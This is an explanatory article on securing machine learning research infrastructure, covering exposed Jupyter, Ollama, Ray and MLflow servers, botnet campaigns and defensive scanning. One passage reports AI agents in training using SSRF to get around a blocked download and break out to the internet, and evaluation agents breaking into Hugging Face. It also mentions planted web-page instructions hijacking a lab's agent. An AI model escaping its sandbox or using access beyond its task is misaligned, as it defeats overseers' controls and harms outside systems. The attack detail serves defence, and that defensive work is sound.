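# Security hygiene of machine learning research and training infrastructure

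## What a machine learning research environment contains and who threatens it

Security hygiene in machine learning research means consistently applying standard precautions to the systems on which people build models. Examples include turning on a password check, replacing a leaked key, installing a published fix and closing a network route that nobody needs. A research environment consists of the computers, networks, storage and services that researchers use to develop, train and evaluate models, as distinct from the production systems that serve customers. It holds expensive computing power, the weights of unreleased models and often confidential data. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

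Much of this work runs on large shared clusters. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such a cluster into four zones. The access zone connects to the outside network and checks who logs in. The management zone contains the administrators' tools, the computing zone contains the machines that do the work, and the storage zone keeps the data. A machine learning group adds its own services, such as notebooks, experiment records, cloud storage and accounts on public model sites. Each connection between these parts usually needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that grants access to whoever holds it.

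### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune a public language model, which means continuing its training on new data, in this case confidential interview transcripts.

The work begins on a laptop, which does little of the computing but stores the researcher's keys to the cluster and the laboratory's cloud account, along with a token for the site that hosts the public model. An attacker who copies these credential files can usually do whatever the researcher can do, from anywhere.

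The researcher uses the laptop to open a notebook server, a web service for running code on a remote machine from a browser. The best-known one is Jupyter. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) describes a notebook as a mix of code, explanatory text and the code's output. All of this is saved in one file, so if a line of code prints a password, the password stays in the document. The server can access everything the researcher's account can access from that machine, including saved keys and neighbouring machines on the network.

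Anyone with access to a Jupyter server can run any program on it, according to Jupyter's documentation, so Jupyter turns on authentication by default. Authentication means checking who is making a request. When a researcher starts the server, it generates a random token and prints it in the terminal, and a browser needs that token to connect. Two lines in a configuration file, which set the token and the password to nothing, remove the check. Authorization governs what an identified user may do, and by default Jupyter allows every authenticated user to do everything.

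Anyone who intercepts an unencrypted token as it crosses a shared cluster's network can read it. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes a campaign by San Diego Supercomputer Center staff to teach users about such risks and urge them to encrypt their notebook traffic.

The notebook is enough for testing on ten transcripts. For the full run, the researcher submits a job to the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which machines and when. Slurm and Kubernetes are common examples. A scheduler runs with high privileges because it starts programs on behalf of many users, and Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker who takes it over can gain those privileges.

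The job also gets a credential. Kubernetes automatically gives each pod, its unit for running a program, the credentials of an assigned "service account", according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. Since version 1.22, this has been a short-lived token that Kubernetes replaces automatically. The researcher's script can normally read that token, and so can every package the script imports. Least privilege, which means giving each person, program and credential only the access its task needs, limits the damage a malicious package can do. The fine-tuning job needs to read one folder of transcripts and write to one folder of results. If its token also gives access to other teams' folders, a malicious package can expose those too.

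While the job runs, it sends its settings and error rates to an experiment tracker such as MLflow, open-source software that records experiments and stores trained models. At the end, it sends the finished weights. The tracker has to accept connections from every job, and it commonly also holds the key to the storage where the weights are kept. The job often gets the tracker's password from an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program. Other code in the job can read it there. For this reason, the developers of Ray, open-source software that spreads Python jobs over many machines, advise users with several tokens to keep them in files.

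The transcripts and the weights are in a storage bucket, a container for files in a cloud provider's storage service. The bucket's safety depends on who can open it. Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address that gives temporary credentials to programs running on a cloud machine, so that users don't have to copy permanent keys onto every machine. The fine-tuning job requests a credential from that address and uses it to read the transcripts. Unless administrators restrict it, any other program on the same machine can make the same request.

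An outsider can exploit this convenience through server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means making a server send requests to places the outsider cannot reach directly. Suppose the tracker can import a dataset from a web address. If an outsider enters the address of the metadata service, the tracker fetches the page and shows them a working cloud credential. Newer metadata services require an extra header or session token, which blocks the simplest version of this attack.

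The environment also connects to a model hub, a public site where people publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best known. The researcher downloaded the original model from the hub and may upload the tuned one. Downloading needs at most a token with read access, while uploading needs one with write access. Because a write token also allows downloads, it is tempting to create only that one. Traffic to the hub is egress, meaning network traffic that leaves the environment. A route that carries model files out can also carry out the transcripts. A default-deny rule blocks all traffic except what administrators have explicitly allowed. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes such a rule for egress from the company's training supercomputers.

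An attacker who gets in at any of these points can try to follow the same connections to other machines and accounts, which is called lateral movement. For example, the attacker might find a notebook token that the researcher pasted into a group chat and use it to open a shell on the cluster. From there, the attacker could find the tracker's password, get the bucket's key from the tracker, and reach the weights in the bucket. None of these steps requires a software flaw. Guo and colleagues warn that on a badly configured cluster, an administrator ("root") on one computing machine may in effect be an administrator on all of them, which would shorten the route.

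The experiment has one more stage. To find out whether the tuned model can do useful work, the researcher runs it as an agent, an AI model that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a package installer over many steps. Nobody has reviewed the commands it will issue, so they belong in a sandbox, an isolated space in which untrusted code runs. For this experiment that could be a container with ten sample transcripts, no cloud key and no route to the bucket. A container shares the core of its host's operating system, so it is a fairly thin wall. In 2024 OpenAI used gVisor, software that adds a further layer of isolation, for some higher-risk tasks. By August 2026 it required stronger isolation for frontier research workloads that execute model-generated or otherwise untrusted code, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. (A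 workload is any program run on the environment, from a training run to a notebook session.)

### How research differs from production

A production server typically runs a few programs that somebody reviewed before release, so its administrators can list those programs and block all others. This approach works poorly on a research cluster. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft adaptation of the US government's standard security controls. It says that a list of permitted software may be impractical where users bring, write or compile their own, because the list would need constant updating. It recommends isolating users to limit the effect of harmful software. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) adapts 60 controls, and its scope includes training AI models.

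The code also changes daily, and researchers install large amounts of it at once. Guo and colleagues cite a data-mining package with 150 dependencies, all of them other people's software. Users regularly modify and recompile their programs to make them run faster, and Guo and colleagues observe that the research community generally treats slowdowns as a higher priority than cataloguing security flaws.

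Teams share accelerators, the specialised chips that train models, because they are expensive and leaving them idle wastes money. Google Cloud therefore promotes running several teams' Ray clusters inside one Kubernetes cluster, but cautions that this separates them well enough only for trusted code and for teams that trust each other with their data. Code from a newly downloaded package hardly counts as trusted, and commands that an agent writes for itself do not count at all. Groups also share credentials. At OpenAI, many research workloads used a common credential for the internal package server until July 2026.

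The draft overlay by Guo and colleagues requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) to enter the cluster, but lets an organisation allow connections between machines inside it without repeating the check. Administrators often let login sessions last indefinitely, since an interruption could break a long job. The draft gives logging in the management zone the highest priority, followed by the access zone, with the storage and computing zones lower. These choices suit a cluster full of scientists running long calculations, but together they put most of the checks at the point of entry. Some research software has required even fewer checks. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) acknowledges that, until November 2025, open-source Ray let anyone with network access to its dashboard interact with the cluster.

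### Three kinds of adversary

Opportunists want something they can use or sell quickly, usually computing power or keys, and do not care whose machine it is. They can mine cryptocurrency on an open notebook server with a good graphics processor, or sell a stolen key to a commercial AI service. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) report in *InferD* that automated scanners index newly exposed AI services within hours. They built a honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks, to imitate Jupyter, MLflow and other services. They designed it for a range of attackers, and expect the most common to be the crudest, programs that send a few fixed probes to every reachable machine and rarely return. Their first deployment also caught a more deliberate attack, in which a program for harvesting cloud credentials arrived from three separate sources. Attackers can also make money from an open server through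 extortion. Jiang and colleagues trace the first ransomware attack on Jupyter notebooks, in 2022, to misconfigured security settings.

Thieves who want weights or data target specific organizations. They may be competitors, governments, or employees with a legitimate login, and they can wait for an opportunity. OpenAI ranked unreleased weights as the most important asset to protect in its research environment, and required several people to approve access to the storage that holds them. Weights cannot stay offline while research continues. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out that developers must put weights on research infrastructure to train models, so the infrastructure and every credential that grants access to it become possible routes to the weights. Universities usually hold less valuable weights, but their clusters may store patient records and other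 personal data.

Agents running as workloads are the newest of the three threats, and they can do harm without a malicious person directing them. An agent that meets an obstacle in its task may look for a way around it that nobody intended. In May 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI had a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not download, and it attempted server-side request forgery (SSRF) against the company's internal package server to get internet access. The attempt failed, but others later succeeded, and in July agents from OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face.

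The agent starts inside the perimeter firewall because a researcher put it there, whereas an opportunist has to get through the firewall first. OpenAI's research sandboxes could give an agent a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer, and many of them came with the shared credential for the package server. A perimeter firewall filters traffic between the environment and the outside world, so it can still block the agent's direct route out, but it doesn't affect what the agent does to other machines inside. Limiting that requires internal boundaries in the same places where research clusters have tended to relax them.

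The three threats can also overlap. An outsider who uses an AI agent to run an attack still has to get past the firewall. But they may gain the use of a program already inside it if they plant instructions in a web page that the laboratory's own agent will read.

### Hygiene and zero-days

Security hygiene means fixing weaknesses that already have a known fix. It can't remove a zero-day, which is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and hasn't yet fixed. An open notebook server is a failure of hygiene, but a group with good hygiene can still be breached through a zero-day. The hard part is being consistent, because if a laboratory has two hundred notebook servers and one lacks a password, anyone who scans for it has a way in.

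In the July 2026 break-in, agents reached the internet through a zero-day in OpenAI's package server, then got into Hugging Face with the help of publicly exposed user tokens. Hygiene could have removed the tokens and, although it could not have patched the server, it could have limited what the agents gained by exploiting it. A zero-day gives an attacker whatever access the vulnerable program has, so a package server that can contact only a handful of registries is much less useful to an attacker than one that can reach the whole internet. OpenAI has since redesigned its network controls on that principle, so that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to gain access to the internet or other internal networks.

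## Finding notebooks and model servers that are open to the internet

By default, a Jupyter notebook server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, through the local address 127.0.0.1 ("localhost"), and requires a token. Opening it to the internet usually takes three changes, and a researcher can have an ordinary reason for each.

Suppose a researcher runs a Jupyter server on a rented cloud machine and wants to use it from a laptop. They set it to listen on 0.0.0.0, meaning all the machine's network interfaces, including the public one. The page still doesn't load, because the cloud provider's firewall blocks the port, the numbered channel on which a program receives connections (8888 by default for Jupyter). So they add a firewall rule that allows the port, and because their home IP address keeps changing, they allow connections from anywhere. Then a colleague has trouble with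 the login token, so they turn off the token requirement, which lets anyone on the internet use the notebook.

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, can be exposed in fewer steps because it has no built-in login to switch off. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a direct installation listens only on localhost, but the standard command for running Ollama in a Docker container makes it listen on every interface. Docker does this whenever a user publishes a container's port without specifying an address. Anyone who runs the command on a cloud machine therefore relies entirely on the firewall to block outside connections.

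Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that these services are exposed partly because many AI tools assume a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one, not only because of carelessness. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, add that developers often assume a local service is safe and forget that containers and port forwarding can make it reachable from outside the machine.

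### Why an open notebook is a remote shell

An outsider who reaches an open notebook can run any program with the rights of the account that started the server, without exploiting a software flaw. Jupyter can also open a terminal in the browser, which gives the outsider a remote shell. An open Ollama server gives outsiders less control. They can run models at the owner's expense and copy or delete them, but they need a software flaw to run their own programs.

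In April 2026, a flaw in the notebook program marimo showed how quickly someone can use such access. Marimo's browser terminal skipped the login check that its other live connections made, so anyone who could reach the server could open a shell, even if the owner had set a password. A public advisory revealed the flaw, CVE-2026-39987, on April 8, and Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes what happened next.

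Within hours of the advisory, Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up honeypots running the vulnerable version. The first attack on them came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Nobody had published attack code, but the advisory named the unprotected address, which gave the attacker enough information to write an attack. The attacker ran a nine-second test, looked around by hand, then came back and spent under three minutes opening a settings file containing fake Amazon cloud keys and searching for SSH keys. Another 125 IP addresses probed the honeypots without exploiting the flaw. Since Sysdig set up its honeypots only after the advisory, someone may have attacked real servers earlier.

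CipherWatch's *Marimo AI Notebook RCE CVE-2026-39987 Exploited at Scale* (2026) cites a later Sysdig count of 662 exploitation events between April 11 and 14. This is a count of events, so there could be far fewer attackers or victims. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on April 23, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). A laboratory that waited for that listing before updating to the fixed version, 0.23.0, would have updated two weeks after the first attack.

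Marimo had about 20,000 stars on GitHub, far fewer than the products that usually attract mass scanning, so being less well known does not keep a tool safe. For the better-known Jupyter notebooks, Jiang and colleagues found that reports mentioning them in the US National Vulnerability Database doubled between 2023 and 2024, although part of that rise could come from more people looking for flaws.

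### How many are open

The latest large count of Jupyter servers appears to be from April 2025. Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for 15 kinds of software used with language models. They found 320,102 services, including 24,531 that looked like Jupyter. They then sent requests to a sample of each kind without logging in.

Of the 379 Jupyter servers in the sample, 53 (14%) responded to a request for system information, such as the version number. None responded to requests for files or for kernels, the processes that run a notebook's code. Jupyter normally returns its version number even when access requires a token, so the 53 responses don't show that anyone could get in. If the sample was random and the probes worked, the true share of open servers was probably below 0.8%, or fewer than 200 of the 24,531, using the rule of thumb that divides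 three by the sample size.

The other 326 did not return a version number, which a working Jupyter server normally would. Many of these records may therefore have been out of date, behind some other login page, or not Jupyter at all. The search matched pages containing the words "Jupyter Notebook", which could include a tutorial.

The overall total also contains duplicates. One domain accounted for 6,206 of the services, all on two addresses. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to automated hosting templates. Honeypots could produce the same pattern, because one decoy machine can imitate many services.

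For Ollama, two counts from the same week differ by a factor of nine. Hou and colleagues found 155,423 servers through FOFA on April 20, 2025. Xu and colleagues found 16,821 in their own scan on April 25. They tried Ollama's default port on every public IPv4 address each day from February 14, 2025 to February 13, 2026, apart from three days of lost data, and counted the addresses that gave a valid Ollama reply.

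Search-engine records of machines that are no longer online can't explain most of the gap, because 309 of the 384 Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled answered. Search engines can also list one machine several times, and these duplicates, along with decoys, may account for much of the rest. Some networks may also have blocked Xu and colleagues' scanner, which ran from a single location and did not cover IPv6 or other ports. The daily scan better indicates how many addresses were open at one time, but its count may be too low.

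Its main contribution is showing how quickly the servers come and go. Over the year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses, of which 26.4% appeared on only one day. The median address appeared on five days, and 10.3% appeared on at least 90. On an average day, about 775 addresses arrived and 761 left. These figures describe addresses, not machines, so a cloud server that gets a new address each time it restarts looks like several short-lived ones. A server that opens and closes between two scans doesn't appear in the data.

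Exposed servers with known flaws were much more likely to disappear than to be upgraded. For each of five flaws, Xu and colleagues took the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Depending on the flaw, 0.43% to 2.90% had been upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared.

Xu and colleagues do not describe any filter for decoy servers (honeypots), which could also have affected their finding about versions. The most common version of Ollama over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024. They interpret its persistence as a sign that people install Ollama and then leave it alone, which may be right. But 0.1.33 is also the last version before the fix for a serious flaw known as Probllama, so someone building a honeypot for that flaw would be likely to imitate it.

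### How quickly attackers find them

Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot, InferD, received its first probes within hours of going online. Over eight weeks from May to July 2026, it recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one request. A substantial share belonged to well-known scanning services, so counting every request as an attack would be wrong.

The credential-harvesting program it caught was more serious. It arrived in 601 requests to an imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to commercial AI services and holds the keys for them. On a real server, the program would have searched about 80 named settings that often contain keys and requested more from the cloud's metadata service. It would then have sent back what it found in the reply to the same request, so a monitor watching for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the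 theft.

InferD provides less information about Jupyter. It detected attempts to run code on its imitation notebook but did not store the code, so what the intruders wanted to run is unknown. Hammouchi and Lenzini describe the single-server deployment as a test of their equipment, not a measurement of the internet.

Some attackers deliberately look for AI services. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control, that XLab saw spreading in early July 2026. One of the botnet's programs queries Shodan, a search engine similar to FOFA, for Ollama and several other AI tools, and puts the addresses it finds near the front of the scanning queue. Infected machines then probe 30 ports on each target, including the default ports of Jupyter, marimo, Ray and MLflow. Every five minutes, another program identifies the address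 ranges that have yielded the largest number of vulnerable machines and schedules more scans there.

The NadMesh botnet has more than 20 ways of breaking in. XLab's breakdown concentrates on services such as Docker, Kubernetes and servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. It doesn't mention Jupyter or marimo. Once inside a machine, NadMesh collects cloud keys, Kubernetes tokens and lists of available models. It also adds its own SSH key and scheduled jobs that reinstall it, so closing the port afterwards does not remove it.

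The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reported that the botnet's operator claims 3,811 unique Amazon Web Services keys on a dashboard. The claim is hard to assess because, according to QiAnXin XLab, the dashboard counts key identifiers, which doesn't show how many of the keys worked, and some could be fakes planted by honeypots like Sysdig's. NadMesh tries to avoid honeypots by blacklisting an address after ten or more failed attempts to install itself, so honeypots may encounter it less often than real servers do. Datadog Security Labs' *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) dated the first public account of the campaign's attack tools to June and described the campaign as still active on August 20.

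### Finding an organization's own open servers

Attackers can find an open notebook with a search engine. Its owner can find it at least as easily because they know which addresses to check. The procedure for finding one has seven steps.

1. List every public address and cloud account the organization has. Cloud providers' management tools can list public addresses and firewall rules that allow traffic from anywhere. Include IPv6 addresses, and check expense claims for accounts that a group opened with a grant or a credit card.
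2. Scan the addresses from a machine outside the organization's network, with written permission. A scan from inside may bypass the firewall and give the wrong answer. Cover all ports, because Jupyter moves to 8889 if 8888 is busy.
3. Identify the program behind each open port from its page title, its response headers or a path that only that program uses.
4. Test whether it answers without a login, using a request that changes nothing. For Jupyter, ask for the list of running kernels. A list, even an empty one, means the server is open. For Ollama, ask for the list of models.
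5. Assign each service to a named person who can say whether anyone still needs it.
6. Close the service, or put it behind a single sign-on gateway, which checks the organization's usual login before passing on any traffic.
7. Repeat the whole procedure on a schedule, including the list of accounts.

Step 4 is the easiest to get wrong, because a login page is weak evidence that a server is secure. The security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the example administrator key, "sk-1234" (The Hacker News, *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key*, 2026). The test should therefore include default and example passwords. A Marimo server with the flaw would have passed even that test, because its ordinary pages required a login. It is therefore also necessary to compare each program's version with published advisories.

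Step 5 can take longer than the scan. Sysdig notes that research teams often install notebooks outside the normal security review, so there may be no record of who started one. Requiring an owner label on every new cloud machine solves this for future scans.

After closing a notebook that was open to the internet, the owner should assume that someone has copied every credential it could read, and replace them all. They should also check for unfamiliar SSH keys and scheduled jobs. Rebuilding the machine from a clean image is usually quicker and more reliable than trying to prove that nobody left anything behind.

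### Giving researchers another way in

Researchers open ports because they need to reach their notebooks, and they will do it again unless they have a convenient alternative. The usual options are an SSH tunnel, a virtual private network (VPN) and a managed notebook hub.

An SSH tunnel carries the browser's traffic through an encrypted login to the remote machine. The notebook can keep listening on localhost, and only SSH is open to the outside. A VPN connects the laptop to the organization's private network, so the researcher can reach internal services remotely. A managed hub, such as JupyterHub, asks users to sign in and then starts a separate notebook server for each of them. The effort estimates below are rough and assume a laboratory with a competent administrator.

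| Method | Who can reach the notebook | Effort | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH tunnel | People with a login on the machine | Minutes per user, plus a command for each session | Other users of a shared machine can reach the same local port |
| VPN | Everyone the VPN allows onto that part of the network | Days to set up, little for each new notebook | A notebook without a token is open to all of them, and to any infected laptop |
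| Managed hub | Each user, after signing in, reaches their own notebook | Days or weeks to set up, then regular maintenance | A flaw in the hub can expose every notebook |

SSH tunnels are free and probably enough for a group of five with one or two machines. But they depend on every user running the right command each time, which becomes less realistic as the group grows. A hub is worth the work for a larger group, because administrators can update one installation and withdraw access when someone leaves. Putting the hub behind a VPN gives some protection if the hub has a flaw.

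Any of these would have kept outsiders away from marimo's terminal, as long as the hub's gateway checked the login on every connection and not just on web pages. The notebook's token is still needed, because a malicious package or an agent running inside the network can connect to any unprotected notebook it can reach without going through the VPN.

### What a daily scan changes

In this invented example, a laboratory starts 10 new notebooks a week, or 520 a year. Two percent of them, about 10 a year, end up open to the internet, and each stays open for three days until the researcher finishes and shuts it down. This gives 520 × 0.02 × 3, or about 31 exposed notebook-days a year.

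Suppose the laboratory scans on a schedule, exposures begin at random times, and each scan finds every notebook open at that moment.

| Schedule | Average time open | Exposed notebook-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| No scan | 3 days | 31 |
| Weekly scan, closed at once | 2.4 days | 25 |
| Daily scan, closed half a day later | 1 day | 10 |
| Daily scan, closed at once | Half a day | 5 |

The weekly scan achieves little because it misses four in seven of the notebooks, which appear and disappear between runs. The daily scan catches all of them. The owner's response time then matters as much as the scan itself, since a half-day delay doubles the remaining exposure.

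Even with the daily scan, the laboratory has about 10 exposures a year, and three quarters of them last at least six hours. InferD received its first probes within hours, so some attackers would probably find an exposed service before the scan does. An alert that fires when someone adds a public firewall rule can shorten detection time to minutes.

It is better still to prevent exposure with a default-deny rule that researchers cannot change without approval. If the rule cut the share of exposed notebooks from 2% to 0.5%, the laboratory would have two or three exposures a year instead of 10. Those exposures would total about eight notebook-days without scanning, and just over one with a daily scan and immediate closure.

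## Securing Ray clusters and MLflow servers

An outsider who finds an open Ray cluster can run code on every machine in it, rather than on one machine as with an open notebook, because Ray is designed to spread users' code across many machines. An MLflow server does much less computing, but it usually holds credentials for the storage and databases where a laboratory keeps its models. For most of their history, neither tool has required a login by default.

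### What Ray's job interface does

A Ray cluster has one head machine and any number of workers. The head machine runs a dashboard, normally on port 8265, which also accepts jobs. A job is a command, such as one that runs a Python script, with a request for a number of processors. Ray runs the command, and the script can divide its work into tasks that Ray's scheduler sends to other machines. The script can also get a list of the machines and send a task to each.

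If the cluster has no login, an outsider who can reach the port can do all of this too. The security company Bishop Fox (2023) submitted a job without credentials, and Ray ran the command and returned its output. This also worked on port 10001, which Ray's client library uses. Such a job can read any dataset, script or key that Ray's account can read on every machine in the cluster.

The damage can extend beyond the cluster. On AWS, Ray's machines had full rights by default to EC2 virtual machines and S3 storage buckets. Bishop Fox obtained a credential with those rights through a separate server-side request forgery flaw in the dashboard, which Ray 2.8.1 fixed. They used the credential to change the startup instructions of an existing virtual machine, which gave them an administrator shell when the machine next booted.

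### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

In August 2023, Bishop Fox reported the missing login to Anyscale, the company that develops Ray. The flaw became CVE-2023-48022 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Bishop Fox rated it critical, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The same entry still marked the flaw as disputed in October 2026.

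Ray's default settings can be considered a vulnerability because they let a stranger run code and delete other people's jobs. Ray offered an optional certificate check but had no permissions system, so even an administrator who turned the check on could not let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting them run code.

Anyscale fixed four related bugs but declined to treat Ray's missing login as a fault. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), it argued that a vulnerability normally gives someone an ability they were not meant to have, whereas Ray is meant to run the code it receives. Anyone who can send Ray a request can already run code, so the security boundary has to lie outside the cluster. Anyscale also worried that a login might provide only "the facade of security", leading users to trust it and neglect to isolate their clusters. It still promised to add one as an extra layer.

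Anyscale was right that a login can't replace isolation, but its argument about definitions doesn't show which default would leave fewer clusters open. Anyscale also worried that a login would give users false confidence, but it offered no evidence for this at the time. Without a login, operators who opened the port without reading the warning would have no second barrier. Anyscale's hosted service already had a login, although a service on the public internet needs one more than a private cluster does.

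The label matters because many organizations decide what to fix by comparing their software versions with lists of CVEs, and upgrading may not change a default that the vendor considers a design choice. In November 2025, the security company VulnCheck tried to register Ray's default as a flaw, since Ray 2.52.0 had just introduced a login but left it off. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated it 9.3. The CVE programme withdrew the new CVE number within a week. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the default was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model", and the new number conflicted with the older one. The absence of a CVE is therefore weak evidence that a tool's defaults are safe.

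### The ShadowRay attacks

According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, attackers were using Ray's job interface by September 2023, about two months before the flaw became public. They needed no secret knowledge because the interface was working as its makers intended.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo described these attacks and named them ShadowRay. The intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data from running workloads. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) gives both the number of servers exposed and the number compromised in the original attacks as "thousands", so the share compromised is unclear.

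Lumelsky and Elbaz found the second campaign in early November 2025, though it may have begun in September 2024. They attribute it to a different group, which called itself IronErn440. The attackers sent many addresses a harmless test job that made any open Ray server contact a web address they were watching. When a server made contact, they submitted another job that listed the cluster's machines and started malicious software on each one. Compromised clusters sent test jobs to other Ray servers to spread the infection.

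The malicious software mined cryptocurrency and was hard to notice. It was designed to use about 60% of a cluster's processors, and its processes had names that looked like parts of the operating system. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed GPUs at 0% use while 23.9 GB of their memory was occupied. An administrator who checks only Ray's dashboard could miss the mining, so it is useful to also check usage figures from the machines or the cloud provider.

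Removing the attackers' accounts did little to stop them. Infected machines fetched new instructions from GitLab every 15 minutes. GitLab removed their account on November 5, and by November 10 the attackers were using GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on November 17, they created a new account within two hours.

The clearest evidence of data theft is that the attackers extracted passwords giving full control of a production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found cloud credentials and proprietary models on compromised machines, and one server had access to a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The attackers could have copied all of this, but the published evidence doesn't show that they did. The theft of computing power is better documented. One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

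### How Oligo counted 230,000 exposed servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet in November 2025. Their charts come from the search engine Shodan, so the figure appears to be a count of search results.

Further down, they give the number as "over 200,000" and note that some of these are honeypots and only "a portion" are confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. They don't give the size of that portion, and they don't describe removing duplicates or testing whether each server would accept a job from a stranger.

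The growth figures are also inconsistent. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe a tenfold increase from the "few thousand" servers they saw during the first campaign, but they would have needed to start with 23,000 to reach 230,000.

For Ollama, a search-engine count was nine times higher than the count from a direct scan. Nobody has published a direct scan for Ray, so the true Ray number could be far below 230,000, and the Ollama ratio can't be used to correct that figure.

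Later sources repeated the number without checking it. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) quotes it directly from Oligo. The description of a June 2026 talk at a conference run by OWASP, a non-profit software security group, repeats it too, but applies the tenfold increase to attacks, whereas Lumelsky and Elbaz applied it to servers (OWASP, 2026). Lumelsky and Elbaz's evidence of attacks on particular clusters is much stronger than their count, and it is enough to justify closing an open cluster immediately.

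### What login Ray has now

Isolation also proved harder than the original design assumed, because a developer's browser is already inside the private boundary. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) explains how a malicious web page could run commands through Ray on a developer's laptop. The page used DNS rebinding to make the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray server as the same site. This worked in Firefox and Safari but not in Chrome.

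Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on August 17, 2026, and gave US federal agencies three days to act. A token login would have stopped the attack even on an older design, because the page could not read or guess the token. Saglam says that every machine and service inside the boundary is, in effect, authorized to submit work. In a research environment, that can include the sandbox where an agent runs.

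When Anyscale announced the login in November 2025, it described it as "opt-out", but users had to turn it on themselves, and this was still true in August 2026. Ray's documentation for the current release describes a gradual change:

| Ray version | Cluster that a script starts on its own machine | Cluster that an operator starts by hand across several machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No token login | No token login |
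| From 2.52 | Off unless the operator turns it on | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| From 2.59 | On | On only if the head machine already has a token; otherwise it starts open and logs a warning |
| From 2.61 | On | On; the head machine refuses to start without a token |

The current documentation still describes version 2.61 as a future release. Until an operator installs it, clusters with many machines, which are the most worth attacking, can start without requiring a login if nobody has created a token.

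The login uses a single token for the whole cluster. The token doesn't expire, and anyone who has it can submit jobs, so removing one person means changing it for everybody. Groups that run Ray on Kubernetes can withdraw one person's access by using Ray 2.55 or later to check users against Kubernetes' own roles. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes how the company's commercial platform enforces network isolation, authentication and access rules for Ray clusters by default.

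### Why an MLflow server leads to everything else

MLflow records experiments, stores trained models, and tracks which version of a model is in production. Newer versions can also run jobs and collect traces, which are detailed logs of what an AI application did.

An MLflow server needs credentials for its storage bucket, a database, and often the machines that train or serve models. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* describes it as a junction for this reason. An intruder can use these credentials to read every project's models or replace the model that customers use. Researchers may overlook this risk if they think of the server as a page of charts.

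MLflow's built-in login is optional. To use it, the operator has to install extra components, set a secret key and turn the login on when starting the server, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*. Three flaws made public in 2026 could still expose operators who had done some or all of this.

#### A default administrator password

MLflow's login configuration file contained a default administrator username and password. If an operator enabled login without changing them, anyone could log in as administrator. According to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), a researcher reported the vulnerability (CVE-2026-2635) in October 2025, and the advisory followed in February 2026.

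Sources disagree about which MLflow version fixes the default-password flaw, CVE-2026-2635. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) gives a test release of 3.8.0, but Zero Day Initiative's advisory, updated on October 20, 2026, gives 3.16.1. Tenable's *MLflow &lt; 3.8.0 Authentication Bypass (ZDI-26-111)* describes a check that reads the version number the server reports and treats 3.8.0 and later as safe without trying the password, so a server running version 3.10 with the default password would pass.

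#### A login that covered only some routes

MLflow has an older part and a newer part, built with different web frameworks. In some configurations, the login check for the newer part covered only one group of addresses. It had no rule for any other address, so MLflow let those requests through without a login. The unprotected addresses included those of the job functions and the function that receives traces.

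CVE-2026-2652 let anyone who could reach the server submit jobs, read their results, cancel them, or insert false traces into the records that a team uses to judge its models, all without logging in. The operator still saw a login page in the browser and had good reason to think it worked. A related flaw, CVE-2026-0545, allowed outsiders to run code if the operator had enabled job execution and approved at least one job function.

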